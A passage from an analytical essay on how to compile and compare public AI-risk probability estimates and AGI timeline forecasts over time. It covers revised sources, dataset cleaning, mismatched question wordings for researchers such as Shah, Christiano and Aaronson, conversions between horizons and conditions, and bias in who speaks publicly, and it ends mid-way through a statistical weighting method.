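AI Impacts also offers old revisions of its wiki pages. The public code repository for PauseAI's website has more than 2,000 recorded changes, and old test builds of the site are still online. In one of them, PauseAI described Hinton's figure as the chance of extinction in the next 30 years if AI is unregulated. The May 2026 copy no longer includes the time span or the condition. The old build is undated, but it describes Emmett Shear as a former short-term chief executive of OpenAI, so it can't be earlier than November 2023. It also lists Jan Leike as leading alignment at OpenAI, a job he left in May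 2024, which suggests the build is from before then. That clue is weaker, because the same list still showed Khan in her old job long after she left.

Aird's database also survives in outside copies. *Daily commit*, an entry in a programmer's change log, shows a copy of his rows with every change marked, even an added line break. The usual resource for statements on other websites is the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, which stores dated copies of web pages. Wikipedia's entry for the physicist Max Tegmark links to an archived copy of the post where he gave his figure.

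Archived copies matter even when the original is still online, because authors revise their own pages. *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2025) explains how Robins reached that estimate. A year later, *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026) gave the earlier article's title as "My P(doom) is 3.38%". Robins may have revised the figure after the article was copied to the forum where the 2.76% version survives. His estimate rose by 14 to 15 points either way, but someone who has both versions of the earlier article without dates could mistake the edit for a second, smaller change of mind.

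### How cleaning a dataset removed the changes of mind

The most thorough collection of public timelines predates all these lists. The Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), paid Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature for predictions about AI. They found 257 made since 1950, 95 of which included a date for human-level AI. Kaj Sotala, a researcher at the institute, categorised the entries, and Armstrong reduced each of the 95 dated predictions to a single year.

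Armstrong explained his coding rules in *AI timeline prediction data*, which announced the data's release. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, and made a judgement call on phrases like "within thirty years". He also published a copy without his coded years and asked others to code it themselves. The data include his own 2007 prediction that AI would arrive in 2207, which he counted as a non-expert's and no longer stood by. The disavowal is as valuable to a panel as the prediction, but it appears only in the announcement.

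AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a cleaned version with 65 entries. AI Impacts removed survey results entered as single predictions, duplicates from different sources, entries that weren't about general AI, and some data gathered in a biased way. It also added a few predictions that the collectors had missed. The mean of Armstrong's years moved from 2040 to 2046, and the median stayed at 2030. AI Impacts' own coding method, which treats years as bounds, gives medians of 2033 and 2037. If AI Impacts had only deleted entries, the thirty missing ones would have a mean of 2027. The additions make that figure rough, but the removed entries probably had earlier dates than the ones that stayed.

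The cleaning rule that matters most here is AI Impacts' removal of "predictions made by the same individual within less than ten years". The rule makes sense for describing the range of opinion, since otherwise a futurist who gives five interviews counts five times. But only repeat predictions can show someone changing their mind. A researcher who forecast 2060 in 2016, 2045 in 2020 and 2032 in 2024 would have only one entry. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, less than ten years ago, so a dataset cleaned this way would contain at most one forecast per person since then and could not show how anyone's views changed over that period.

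AI Impacts moved the deleted entries to the last sheet of its spreadsheet and gave a reason for most of them, so a researcher could restore the repeats in an afternoon.

### The column that was not about expertise

The same dataset produced a well-known false finding. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, compared 62 predictions by "experts" with 33 by "non-experts" and saw no difference between the groups. The most common forecast in both was that AI would come in 16 to 25 years, which 21 of the expert predictions and 13 of the others gave.

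In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. It did have a column called "expert authority", one of several recording how each person had arrived at their prediction. As far as Grace could tell, this column marked predictions that rested on expert judgement without further argument, whether the predictor's own or someone else's. It would therefore exclude an AI researcher who gave reasons and include an amateur who relied on an expert. The column marked 62 predictions and left 33 unmarked, exactly the sizes of the paper's expert and non-expert groups. Sotala agreed that the paper must have used this column to separate experts from non-experts.

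Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were on both sides of the comparison because they had cited expert authority on one occasion and something else on another. Their entries were only a little over a tenth of the data, so they don't account for the whole error. Grace also found AI researchers such as Ben Goertzel and Marcus Hutter among the supposed non-experts. When Armstrong regrouped an edited version of the data by occupation, 54% of predictions from researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI) were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% from other AI researchers and 13% from people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists, though some of these groups are very small.

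Sorting the spreadsheet by name would have exposed the error, because it listed Kurzweil as an expert in one row and a non-expert in another. A panel makes this check easy, since each person's background should match across their rows. The error remained for more than three years, and Grace could find it only because Armstrong and Sotala had published their data.

### Where to start, and what to recheck

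For p(doom) before 2023, the best starting point is the AI Impacts table together with Aird's notes, because both keep old estimates and describe the event being estimated. Carlsmith is the only person in these sources with a ready-made pair of answers to the same question. After 2023, the richest source is Wikipedia's page history, supplemented by PauseAI's old copies. The Simon Fraser chart can be used to label people but shouldn't be used for numbers. For timelines, one would use the original 95 MIRI entries, including the repeats, and then Taylor's lists. These timeline sources have little coverage between 2012 and 2023.

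None of these lists can go into a panel until their entries have been checked against the original statements. The first check is whether the person was giving their own estimate. Karnofsky's entry fails this check, and correcting its date would not fix that. The second is the date the person spoke or wrote, rather than the date of the article or edit, and the third is the event, time span and conditions. The panel should include the exact words beside any number, so that someone who disagrees with the coding can redo it. Some entries can't be included yet because their sources are private. For example, AI Impacts gives the source of the forecaster Peter Wildeford's 22% as a Slack channel and a private conversation, which nobody outside can check unless Wildeford confirms it.

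Checking the original source can also add data. In the interview behind Legg's misdated entry, he gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. In the 2025 list, jessicata quotes him as giving a 50% chance of AGI "in the next 3 years", which again means 2028. If he meant roughly the same thing by both terms, these are two separate statements, made fourteen years apart, with the same median.

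## Telling a change of mind from a change of question

Legg's two forecasts agree only if he meant roughly the same thing by "human-level machine intelligence" in 2011 and "AGI" in 2025. Almost any two statements by one person raise a similar doubt. It is more serious for p(doom), because the outcomes people call doom differ much more than definitions of advanced AI do.

A person's estimate of AI risk can vary widely with the question asked, even if their beliefs stay the same. Peter Wildeford's forecast, reproduced by AI Impacts, is an example. He split the rest of the century into scenarios and gave each a probability. The scenarios in which AI leads to human extinction add up to 1.2%. Those in which an AI outside human control takes over the world, with or without killing everyone, add up to 14%. The total is about 25% if one also counts the futures in which a few people seize the world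 with AI's help, or in which humanity controls AI but abuses animals or digital minds. He also gave a 22% chance that very capable AI won't arrive this century, so the total rises to about 32% if one assumes that it will.

Two statements by the same person can differ in:

- The event. In June 2023 Matthew Barnett, replying to a forum question titled *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, put the chance that AI suddenly takes over and quickly kills everyone in the single digits. His figure for human extinction or disempowerment from any cause was higher.
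- The horizon. In the AI Impacts table, Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070 and Ord's to 2120, while the researcher Andrew Critch estimated the chance that humanity won't survive the next 50 years.
- The condition. Ord gave 10% for a catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and 20% for humanity losing its future if something more intelligent than people appears this century.
- The amount of safety work the speaker assumes. Adam Gleave put the chance that AI causes a significant risk of harm at 60 to 70% with no safety work, 30 to 40% with a middling amount, and 10 to 20% in the best case.
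- The form. People give single numbers, ranges, bounds such as "greater than 10%", and phrases.

Press lists usually leave most of this out. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) presents three statements as estimates of the same thing: Elon Musk's figure of around 20%, Dario Amodei's 10 to 25% for a catastrophic outcome, and Yann LeCun's remark that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Someone who builds a trajectory from several articles like this can't tell whether the question changed between them.

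### Rohin Shah: three questions in one answer

The AI Impacts table lists Rohin Shah, who now heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, at 10% in 2019, 5% in 2020 and 33 to 70% in 2021. On a chart, he would seem to have halved his estimate and then raised it at least sixfold.

The 10% comes from AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in August 2019, when he was a PhD student at Berkeley. Asya Bergal asked him how likely it was that things would go well by default, "without additional intervention by us doing safety research or something like that". He said 80 to 90%, worried that 90% was overconfident, and then settled on 90%, which leaves a 10% chance that things would not go well. This was his view before he took other researchers' opinions into account, and according to a note in the transcript, he was considering only AI systems that pursue goals other than our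 own.

People soon described even this one figure in different ways. Bergal, in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, wrote that Shah gave a 90% chance that AI systems "will be safe". The interview summary describes the same 90% as the chance that AI won't cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans". A commenter complained that these were different claims, and Shah replied that the narrow one was the best. He also advised against taking the number too seriously, since at another time of day he might have said 80% or 95%.

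Shah's 5% and 10% estimates differ in their assumption about safety work. In the discussion under Bergal's post, he supposed that longtermists (people who give great weight to the far future, and who were doing much of the work on AI safety) could halve the risk, which lowered his estimate from 10% to 5%. He called the 5% "very made up, even more so than" the 10%. He gave 5% again on the Future of Life Institute podcast *An Overview of Technical AI Alignment in 2018 and 2019* (2020).

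In Future of Life Institute's *Rohin Shah on the State of AGI Safety Research in 2021*, from November 2021, he put the chance of extinction from AI that doesn't do what its makers intend at 5%, or 10% if longtermists did nothing. For a world in which no one tries to address the problem and companies release systems that were obviously causing harm in training, he said "maybe 33%, maybe 70%". He gave all these figures together, so the rise from 5% to 33–70% in the AI Impacts table reflects only the change of question.

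Shah did report one real change, a rise to about 9% later in 2020, which the table omits. He thought the same pessimism about sudden jumps should maybe add five points to his figure without longtermists, bringing it to 15%. In 2019 he had put the chance of doom at about 70% if AI went from below human level to far above it within a week, so he would only have had to think such a jump seven or eight points more likely to account for the extra five points.

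In the 2021 interview, he went back to 5% and 10%. He called them his "cached answer" and said he was too anchored on his old estimates to produce new ones. It's more likely that he repeated the numbers he remembered than that he had become more optimistic again. A compiler who compared only his 2020 and 2021 answers to the same question would conclude that his view was stable, though by his own account he had not thought it through again.

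### Paul Christiano and the fifty-fifty headline

On 13 March 2023, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023) listed Paul Christiano, who used to run OpenAI's language model alignment team, at 10 to 20%. OpenAI released GPT-4 the next day. On 3 May, Fortune (2023) quoted him saying on a podcast that there might be a "50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. Someone who saw only these two figures might well conclude that GPT-4 had at least doubled his estimate.

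But the article also quotes him as putting the chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead at 10 to 20%. The two numbers answer different questions. Christiano had published a breakdown of his estimates in late April, and *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* sets it out as follows:

- AI takeover: 22%. Of this, 15% is for AI that humans build and 7% for AI that those systems go on to build.
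- Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI: 20%. Takeover accounts for 11%, and other causes, such as a more destructive war, for 9%.
- Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI: 46%. This consists of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death without takeover, and 15% for other ways of going wrong, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

The "50-50" is the 46% rounded, and over half of that 46% involves no takeover. The 11% for a takeover in which most people die falls within the 10 to 20% he gave on the podcast for about the same event.

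His 2019 figure is harder to compare with these because it estimates how much worse the future would be, not the probability of an event. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said that failing to align AI amounted to "like 10% doominess". When an interviewer asked what that meant, he explained that the future would be 10% worse, on average, than it would otherwise be. The figure left out most of the things people worry about with AI, and he thought it would be higher if AI came soon.

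To turn an expected loss into a probability, one has to know how bad the event would be:

expected loss = probability of takeover × average share of the future's value that a takeover destroys

If a takeover destroys 90% of the value, a 10% expected loss implies an 11% chance of takeover, which means his estimate had doubled by 2023. If it destroys 45%, the implied chance is 22%, and his estimate didn't change. In 2019 he said that even unaligned AI was "probably not that bad", which favours the second reading, but he gave no figure for the share of value lost. The 2019 and 2023 statements therefore don't show whether he became more worried.

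A closer match to his 2019 estimate comes from December 2021, when he told the AI X-risk Research Podcast, AXRP (2021), that a failure to align AI would make the future "10% or 20% worse" in expectation. He had used the same measure in 2019, when his figure was 10%. He may have become a little more pessimistic in those two years. But he had also said in 2019 that his answers varied from day to day more through inconsistency than through real changes of view, so the difference is too small to count as a change.

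### Scott Aaronson's two definitions

Scott Aaronson gave 2% in 2023 and 5 to 50% in October 2026. In the AI Impacts table, the 2% is for the generative AI race playing "a central causal role in the extinction of humanity". In *On being wrong about AI*, from December 2023, Aaronson described it more narrowly, as his probability for something like the "paperclip maximizer", an AI that pursues an arbitrary goal and destroys humanity in the process. He said he had a "much higher probability" for an existential catastrophe in which AI was causally involved. He gave no figure for that because he would first have had to decide how large a part AI had to play, which he compared to asking whether Facebook played a critical causal role in Donald Trump's 2016 victory.

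The 2026 figure is for the broader event. He said it depended on the definition of doom and covered "all kinds of scenarios where humans doom themselves" with AI in a causal role. The fair comparison is therefore between "much higher" than 2% in 2023 and 5 to 50% in 2026. These are easily compatible, so he could have become more worried, become less worried or stayed the same.

Aaronson's 2% also partly reflected what he thought his friends would find sane. He joked that he had used a "rigorous Bayesian methodology", taking the geometric mean of the figure his rationalist friends would accept, about 50%, and the figure his other friends would accept, about 0.1%, which does come to about 2%. If his other friends had moved to 2%, the same formula would have given 10% without any change in his own view.

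Aaronson's post describes a real change of mind about timing. On a podcast with Yudkowsky in 2009, he said that for all he knew superhuman AI might be thousands of years away. In 2023 he wrote that he had been wrong not to take more seriously the possibility that AI might transform civilisation within a decade, and that he had "updated, hard" sometime during the pandemic. He dated the update from memory, but his 2009 statement is on record.

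### Converting between horizons

Some mismatches look like a matter of arithmetic. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within 30 years, and later gives a figure for the next ten. If the risk is the same every year, the probability p over one period converts to another like this:

new probability = 1 − (1 − p)^(new period ÷ old period)

If the annual risk is constant, a 10% risk over 30 years is equivalent to about 3.5% over ten years and about 30% over a hundred. On that assumption, someone who says "10% in 30 years" and later "4% in ten" has barely changed their estimate.

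Constant risk is a reasonable model for asteroids, but a doubtful one for AI. Most people who worry about AI expect the danger to come soon after one invention, and to depend on whether humanity handles that invention well. The chance of catastrophe by a given date is then roughly the chance that the invention has arrived by then, multiplied by the chance that it goes badly. Consider two people who both think it would go badly 20% of the time:

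| | Within 10 years | Within 30 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant yearly risk | 3.5% | 10% | 30% |
| First person's chance of the invention | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| First person's chance of catastrophe | 4% | 10% | 16% |
| Second person's chance of the invention | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| Second person's chance of catastrophe | 9% | 10% | 11% |

Both people would say "10% in 30 years". The second thinks the invention will come soon if it comes at all, so most of the danger falls in the first decade. The constant-risk formula would give less than half of that person's ten-year figure and nearly three times their hundred-year figure. Without any assumption about timing, 10% over 30 years implies only that the ten-year figure is at most 10% and the hundred-year figure is at least 10%.

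Some horizons have no calendar date. Christiano's ten-year horizon starts when somebody builds powerful AI, and Legg's one-year horizon in 2011 started with something like human-level AI. Converting either into a probability by 2050 requires the speaker's AI timeline from when they made the statement. Fixed dates also complicate comparisons over time, since "by 2070" covers fewer years each time the speaker repeats it.

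### Converting between conditions

A conditional estimate converts in a similar way:

chance of catastrophe = chance of superintelligence × chance of catastrophe if it arrives

The formula leaves out catastrophes that don't require superintelligence. Ord's two figures, 10% and 20%, fit it if he thought there was about an even chance that something more intelligent than people would arrive this century.

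Suppose someone has always thought that superintelligence, if built, would have a 50% chance of causing catastrophe. If they put the chance of superintelligence by some date at 40%, their unconditional p(doom) is 20%. If they later raise that chance to 80%, their p(doom) rises to 40%, though they have changed their mind only about how likely superintelligence is by that date. A panel that recorded only unconditional figures could therefore make it look as if people had come to think superintelligence more dangerous when they had only come to expect it sooner. If the same person had instead answered the conditional question the second time, their figure would have gone from 20% to 50% even if their beliefs had not changed.

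The conversion requires the speaker's own probability of superintelligence for the same date and horizon, which few people give. It also treats the conditional estimate as fixed, though it may vary with when AI arrives. Christiano's expected loss was higher if AI came soon, and Shah thought his 5% would be very slightly higher if AGI arrived this century, because there would be less time to prepare. No formula converts between estimates that do and don't assume safety work, because the difference depends on how much the speaker thinks the work will help. Shah thought longtermists might halve the risk, while Critch gave 80% overall and above 90% without a major international effort to regulate AI.

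### Ranges, bounds and phrases

AI Impacts found a good way to code imprecise timeline statements when it cleaned the MIRI dataset. It recorded up to two years for each statement. The minimum probable year is the earliest year by which the statement implies AI is more likely than not to have arrived. The maximum improbable year is the latest year by which the statement implies AI is less likely than not to have arrived. "AI will arrive in about 2045" gives 2045 for both. "I disagree that we will have human-level AI in 2050" gives a maximum improbable year of 2050 but no minimum probable year, because the speaker might think AI is coming in 2055 or never.

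Recording bounds instead of a single year avoids inventing precision. Armstrong's single-year coding could place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, which the speakers probably didn't intend. But the bounds also depend on the question asked. If a person expects AI by 2030 and an interviewer asks whether it will exist in 2060, they will say yes, and the coder will enter 2060 as the minimum probable year. That year is therefore only an upper limit on the speaker's median.

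The same approach works for p(doom), if the coder records the lowest and highest probabilities that fit each statement:

| Statement | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2021: "10% or 20% worse" in expectation | 10% | 20% |
| Carlsmith, 2022: greater than 10% | just over 10% | 100% |
| Barnett, 2023: "in the single digits" | above 0% | just under 10% |
| Aaronson, December 2023: "much higher" than 2% | over 2% | 100% |
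| LeCun, quoted in 2026: "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | 0% | his own figure for nuclear war |

The smallest possible change between two statements is the lowest later value minus the highest earlier one, and the largest is the highest later value minus the lowest earlier one. Carlsmith went from 5% to more than 10% on the same question, so his estimate rose by at least five points, though he never gave a second exact number. Christiano's expected loss was 10% in 2019 and 10 to 20% in 2021, so it rose by between zero and ten points. Under Aaronson's broad definition, his estimate could have fallen by as much as 95 points or risen by as much as 48, so the two statements don't show whether it went up or down.

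LeCun's remarks show why coders shouldn't treat an upper limit as a point estimate. He first said that AI doom was less likely than an asteroid wiping us out, and later that it was less likely than nuclear war. The two remarks are compatible, because nuclear war is much more likely than such an asteroid strike, so someone who thinks doom is less likely than the strike also thinks it is less likely than nuclear war. But a coder who converted both remarks into point estimates would find his p(doom) rising steeply.

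Replacing a range with its midpoint is also a mistake. The midpoint of Aaronson's 5 to 50% is 27.5% and the geometric mean is about 16%, and nothing he said favours one over the other. His range covers different definitions of doom, while Shah's 33 to 70% expresses uncertainty about a single scenario. A coder should note which kind of range it is, if the speaker makes that clear.

Phrases are harder to compare than numbers. In 1951 American intelligence officials agreed to write that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of those officials, later asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind. He recalled in a 1964 essay, *Words of Estimative Probability*, that their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, though they had all approved the wording. Kent proposed giving such words fixed meanings, with "probable" standing for about 75%, but podcast guests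 follow no such scale. Hinton's "significant chance" could cover a range just as wide.

Shah's most recent statement also gives no number. In an interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, Shah said some arguments made catastrophic misalignment plausible, but none rose to the level of "I'm expecting this to happen by default". The published summary has him calling it "plausible but unlikely". His own words support an upper limit of about 50%, and "unlikely", if he would accept the word, doesn't lower that limit much. This is compatible with the 10% he gave in 2021, but equally with 3% or 30%, so his current number should stay blank.

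### Whether to discard pairs that don't match

The simplest policy is to count a change only when both statements have the same event, horizon, condition and assumption about safety work. The remaining cases are easy to interpret, but there are very few of them. Of the three people above, Christiano has one matched pair, Shah has a few answers he was partly reciting, and Aaronson has no informative pair. The people who qualify are also unusual, since those who reuse a definition tend to be those who publish careful estimates. Examples are Carlsmith, and Robins, who compared his own figures a year apart and explained the rise. An executive who answers whatever an interviewer asks will almost never qualify.

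The alternative is to keep every statement and adjust for differences in the question. Some people have answered two versions of the question at once, so a statistical model could estimate the typical gap between their answers and use it to correct everyone else's figures. This would use far more of the record and would work well if the gap were similar from person to person.

The ratio between answers to different questions varies from person to person. Wildeford's total for all AI catastrophes is 21 times his figure for extinction. Christiano's 46% for a damaged future is only 2.3 times his 20% for most humans dying, an event not far from extinction. Dividing by seven, a correction midway between the two ratios, would turn Christiano's 46% into less than 7% for an event to which he gave 20%. If he repeated the 20% a year later, the model would show his estimate tripling. The ratios for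 safety work vary as much. Gleave's estimate without any safety work is about twice his middle estimate, while Shah's estimate for a world where nobody tries is about seven to fourteen times his overall one.

Discarding is therefore the better default, with one exception. Extinction is also a catastrophe, so a consistent person can't give extinction a higher probability than catastrophe in general, or a shorter period a higher probability than a longer one that contains it. If somebody gave 5% for any AI catastrophe by 2100 and later gave 10% for extinction by 2050, their estimate must have risen. The exception often doesn't apply, because the later number is often lower for a narrower event or higher for a broader one. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris went from 50% for AI-induced existential risk in 2020 to 25% in 2023 for an AI coup, which is probably a narrower event. Katja Grace's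 two figures went the other way, with the higher number for the broader event. Both pairs could reflect a change of mind or only a change of question.

A conversion can also work for one person if that person supplied it. A compiler can use Christiano's April 2023 breakdown to compare a later takeover figure with his 22%, a later mass-death figure with his 20%, and a later "doom" figure with his 46%, as long as he says which one he means.

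## Who speaks, and when

Every comparison so far has started from two public statements by the same person. Most people with a view about AI risk have never made one, so a panel leaves them out. The people it includes speak when they have something to say or when somebody asks, not at fixed intervals. The timing may depend on what they believe or on how their belief has just changed, which statisticians call informative timing. Linking statements by name accounts for changes in a group's membership, but it doesn't add the people who never speak or show what anyone thought between statements.

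### Why early forecasts get into print

AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* gives five reasons to expect that people who think human-level AI is close will leave more of a public trace than people who think it is far off:

- People tend to state beliefs that they think others don't share. "Homeopathy works" gets more Google results than "homeopathy doesn't work", though that probably doesn't reflect what most people believe. This favours unusual forecasts of both kinds, very early and very late.
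- Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has more reason to worry about it than someone who expects it in a hundred, and so talks about it more. Publishers probably prefer the more alarming book too.
- Compilers may record "AI will arrive by then" as a prediction and ignore "AI will not arrive by then". The original MIRI dataset included Ray Kurzweil's side of a bet on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, but left out his opponent's.
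- Even a careful compiler can't record what a sceptic never mentions. If ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the century, only those who expect it before 2050 will put it in their book.
- People are more likely to join a field if they are optimistic about its progress, so experts' forecasts may be early compared with everyone else's.

The last reason applies to expert surveys as much as to experts' public statements, but the others should matter less in surveys. Respondents don't need a surprising opinion to justify answering, usually agree to take part before they see the questions, and get no public credit for their views.

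People can still decline surveys because of their views. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers Grace's team invited in 2023. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that he read the questions and declined, objecting that many of them took the perspective of people who fear extinction. Only 15% of those invited took part. Grace and colleagues paid respondents and revealed little about the subject beforehand, and they found no large response bias when they checked. Only about 8% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so enthusiasts for the topic did not dominate the sample.

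### Surveys against statements

To estimate how much these biases matter, AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public predictions by similar kinds of people in its cleaned MIRI dataset. The years are median predicted dates for human-level AI.

| Survey | Survey median | Comparable public statements | Survey minus statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel's interviews, AI researchers | 2062 | 2051 | +11 years |
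| Kruel's interviews, AGI researchers | 2031 | 2033 | −2 years |
| AGI-09 conference | 2040 | 2033 | +7 years |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 2050 | 2033–2062 | within range |
| Klein | 2050 | 2030–2062 | within range |
| AI@50 conference | 2056 | 2051–2062 | within range |
| Bainbridge | 2085 | 2062 | +23 years |

The four differences average just under ten years. AI Impacts roughly estimates the gap as "on the order of a decade" in one place and as less than a decade in another.

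The matching is very loose. AI Impacts sorted people into AGI researchers, other AI researchers, futurists and everyone else after a cursory look at who had answered the surveys. For the years since 2000, the dataset has 16 predictions from AI researchers, 13 from AGI researchers and six from each of the other two groups. Kruel's interviews count on both sides of the comparison because they fall somewhere between a survey and a set of public statements. The years from public statements are upper limits, so the true gap may be larger than the one in the table.

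The largest difference is the least reliable. The Bainbridge survey covered people outside AI and futurism, and AI Impacts compared it with a median of 2062 for statements by such people. Elsewhere on the same page, AI Impacts gives the median for their statements since 2000 as 2101. With that figure, the survey's median would be 16 years earlier than the median for statements, and the average of the four differences would be zero. There are good reasons to expect the bias, but the estimate of a decade depends on how one classifies a handful of people.

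Some sceptics may enter the record only when they change their minds, and this bias would not cancel out in a comparison over time as a constant one largely would. In his March 2023 interview, Hinton mentioned his old forecast that general-purpose AI was 20 to 50 years away because he was giving it up. Someone who still held that forecast had less reason to mention it.

The yearly lists of predictions that jessicata compiles are convenience samples, biased both by what speakers choose to predict and by what she chooses to include. She prefers specific, near-term forecasts because she can check them sooner. Of the eleven forecasts about 2025 that she evaluated, eight predicted more than happened. She adds that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely to expect impressive AI soon, so these results aren't a fair test of what forecasters in general thought. One reader suggested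 a script that would collect every casual prediction by the hundred or so most prominent AI commentators. That would remove the compiler's taste from the selection, but the commentators would still decide what to predict.

### How public p(doom) figures compare with surveys

*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, with data from February 2026, is the closest thing to a survey of the people who talk most about p(doom). The organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who let the organisers share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

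The best-known public list of p(doom) figures has 39 names, but the entries for Altman, Hassabis and Karnofsky aren't usable estimates. For the other 36, the median is 10% using the low end of each person's range and about 38% using the high end. The survey's 25% falls between the two, so the medians don't show much.

The two groups differ more at the extremes. Ten of the 39 people on the public list (26%) gave 70% or more, compared with nine of the 59 summit respondents (15%). Four people on the list gave about 1% or less, while nobody in the survey went below 5%. This fits the idea that unusual opinions are more likely to become public. The difference at the low end is weak evidence for it, because the organisers did not invite people who dismiss the risk. The difference at the high end is more informative, since most attendees already thought the danger was worth working on. But commenters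 on the survey complained that it drew heavily on one cluster of like-minded organisations and might have missed the sharpest critics on every side, including Yudkowsky. If so, the survey may understate how many specialists give very high figures.

Surveys of wider groups give lower numbers:

| Group | Date | Median | What they estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 AI safety leaders | 2026 | 25% | extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause |
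| 2,778 published AI researchers | 2023 | 5% or 10%, depending on the wording | extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI |
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament | 2022 | 3% | extinction from AI by 2100 |
| 88 superforecasters in the same tournament | 2022 | 0.38% | extinction from AI by 2100 |

The tournament figures are from a study by Karger et al. that Grace et al. cite. The four groups differ in date, event and membership, so the table can't isolate the effect of speaking in public. It does show that the views of well-known people are a poor guide to what the average AI researcher would say.

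People who have thought about AI risk tend to be more worried about it. Grace and colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about the subject gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, similarly found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with safety concepts. Whether thinking causes worry or the reverse, the people with the most to say will usually have higher estimates.

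How a question is asked also affects what people say. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers to say in their own words what worried them most about AI. Only 3% put existential risk first. Many researchers will give extinction a 5% chance if someone asks for a number, but very few would raise it themselves, so a record of volunteered remarks about extinction comes from those few.

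Sceptics often speak about AI risk only on special occasions. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and isn't among the 39, gave an estimate in a statement for the AI Insight Forum, a series of US Senate meetings. He put the chance of AI causing human extinction in the next hundred years at one in ten million.

There is also some evidence that public estimates are biased low. *Existential risk from AI survey results* reports an earlier survey of people working on AI safety. In the comments, someone who had collected published estimates noticed that the survey's estimates were notably higher, even compared with Ord's and Carlsmith's. A commenter suggested that people with lower estimates may be more willing to attach their names to them. Carlsmith and Ord were also answering somewhat different questions, so the comparison is weak, but it is a reason not to assume that public estimates are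 always too high.

### A hundred people, sixteen statements

Suppose a panel includes everyone, a hundred people in all, and each gives a p(doom) of 20% on the same carefully worded question. A few years later, ten have risen to 40%, ten have fallen to zero, and eighty have stayed at 20%. The average change is zero, even though one person in five has changed their mind.

Nobody asks people about their views again, so the record depends on who speaks up. Someone who has become alarmed has a 0.6 chance of saying so in public. Someone who has stopped worrying has a 0.2 chance, and someone whose view hasn't changed has a 0.1 chance of repeating it.

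| | Rose 20 points | Fell 20 points | Stayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 10 | 10 | 80 | 100 |
| Chance of speaking | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| People who speak, on average | 6 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| Weight for each speaker | 1.67 | 5 | 10 | |
| People after weighting | 10 | 10 | 80 | 100 |

The record contains 16 people, of whom six moved up 20 points and two moved down 20. Half of them changed their minds, and the average change was a rise of (6 × 20 − 2 × 20) ÷ 16 = 5 points. All 16 honestly answered the same question on both dates, so matching the questions and following individuals by name would not reveal the error.

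The correction is to count each speaker as standing for the silent people like them, by dividing by the chance that they would speak:

weighted average change = sum of (change ÷ chance of speaking) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ chance of speaking)

Each of the eight people who stayed at 20% and said so has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10, so together they represent all eighty who stayed. The six who rose count as ten people, and the two who fell also count as ten. With these weights, the average change is again zero and the share who changed is again one fifth.

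This works only if the compiler has the right chances of speaking for each group. Suppose the compiler knows that people who change their minds speak 40% of the time (eight of the twenty did) but doesn't know that risers and fallers speak at different rates. The six risers then count as 15 people and the two fallers as five. The estimated share of people who changed is correct, at 20%, but the record still shows an average rise of two points.

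The method can also fail by chance. If each of the ten people whose belief in AI risk fell has a 0.2 chance of speaking, all ten will stay silent about 11% of the time. The record would then include no one from that group, so weighting could not correct for their absence.

### What medical statisticians do about it

Doctors face the same problem when they study patients who tend to visit a clinic when ill. Yiu and Su (2023), in *Accommodating informative visit times for analysing irregular longitudinal data*, describe a Toronto clinic that follows more than 1,000 people with psoriatic arthritis, a disease that inflames the joints. The clinic schedules a visit every six to twelve months, but patients may also come in during a flare, so averaging all the visits makes the disease look worse than it is.

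Lin, Scharfstein and Rosenheck (2004), in *Analysis of longitudinal data with irregular, outcome‐dependent follow‐up*, proposed weighting each visit by the inverse of its probability, and tried it on a study of homeless people with mental illness whose follow-ups had no fixed dates. The analyst first estimates how each patient's recorded history affects the rate at which they visit, usually with a model of the form

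rate of visits = baseline rate × exp(γ × history)

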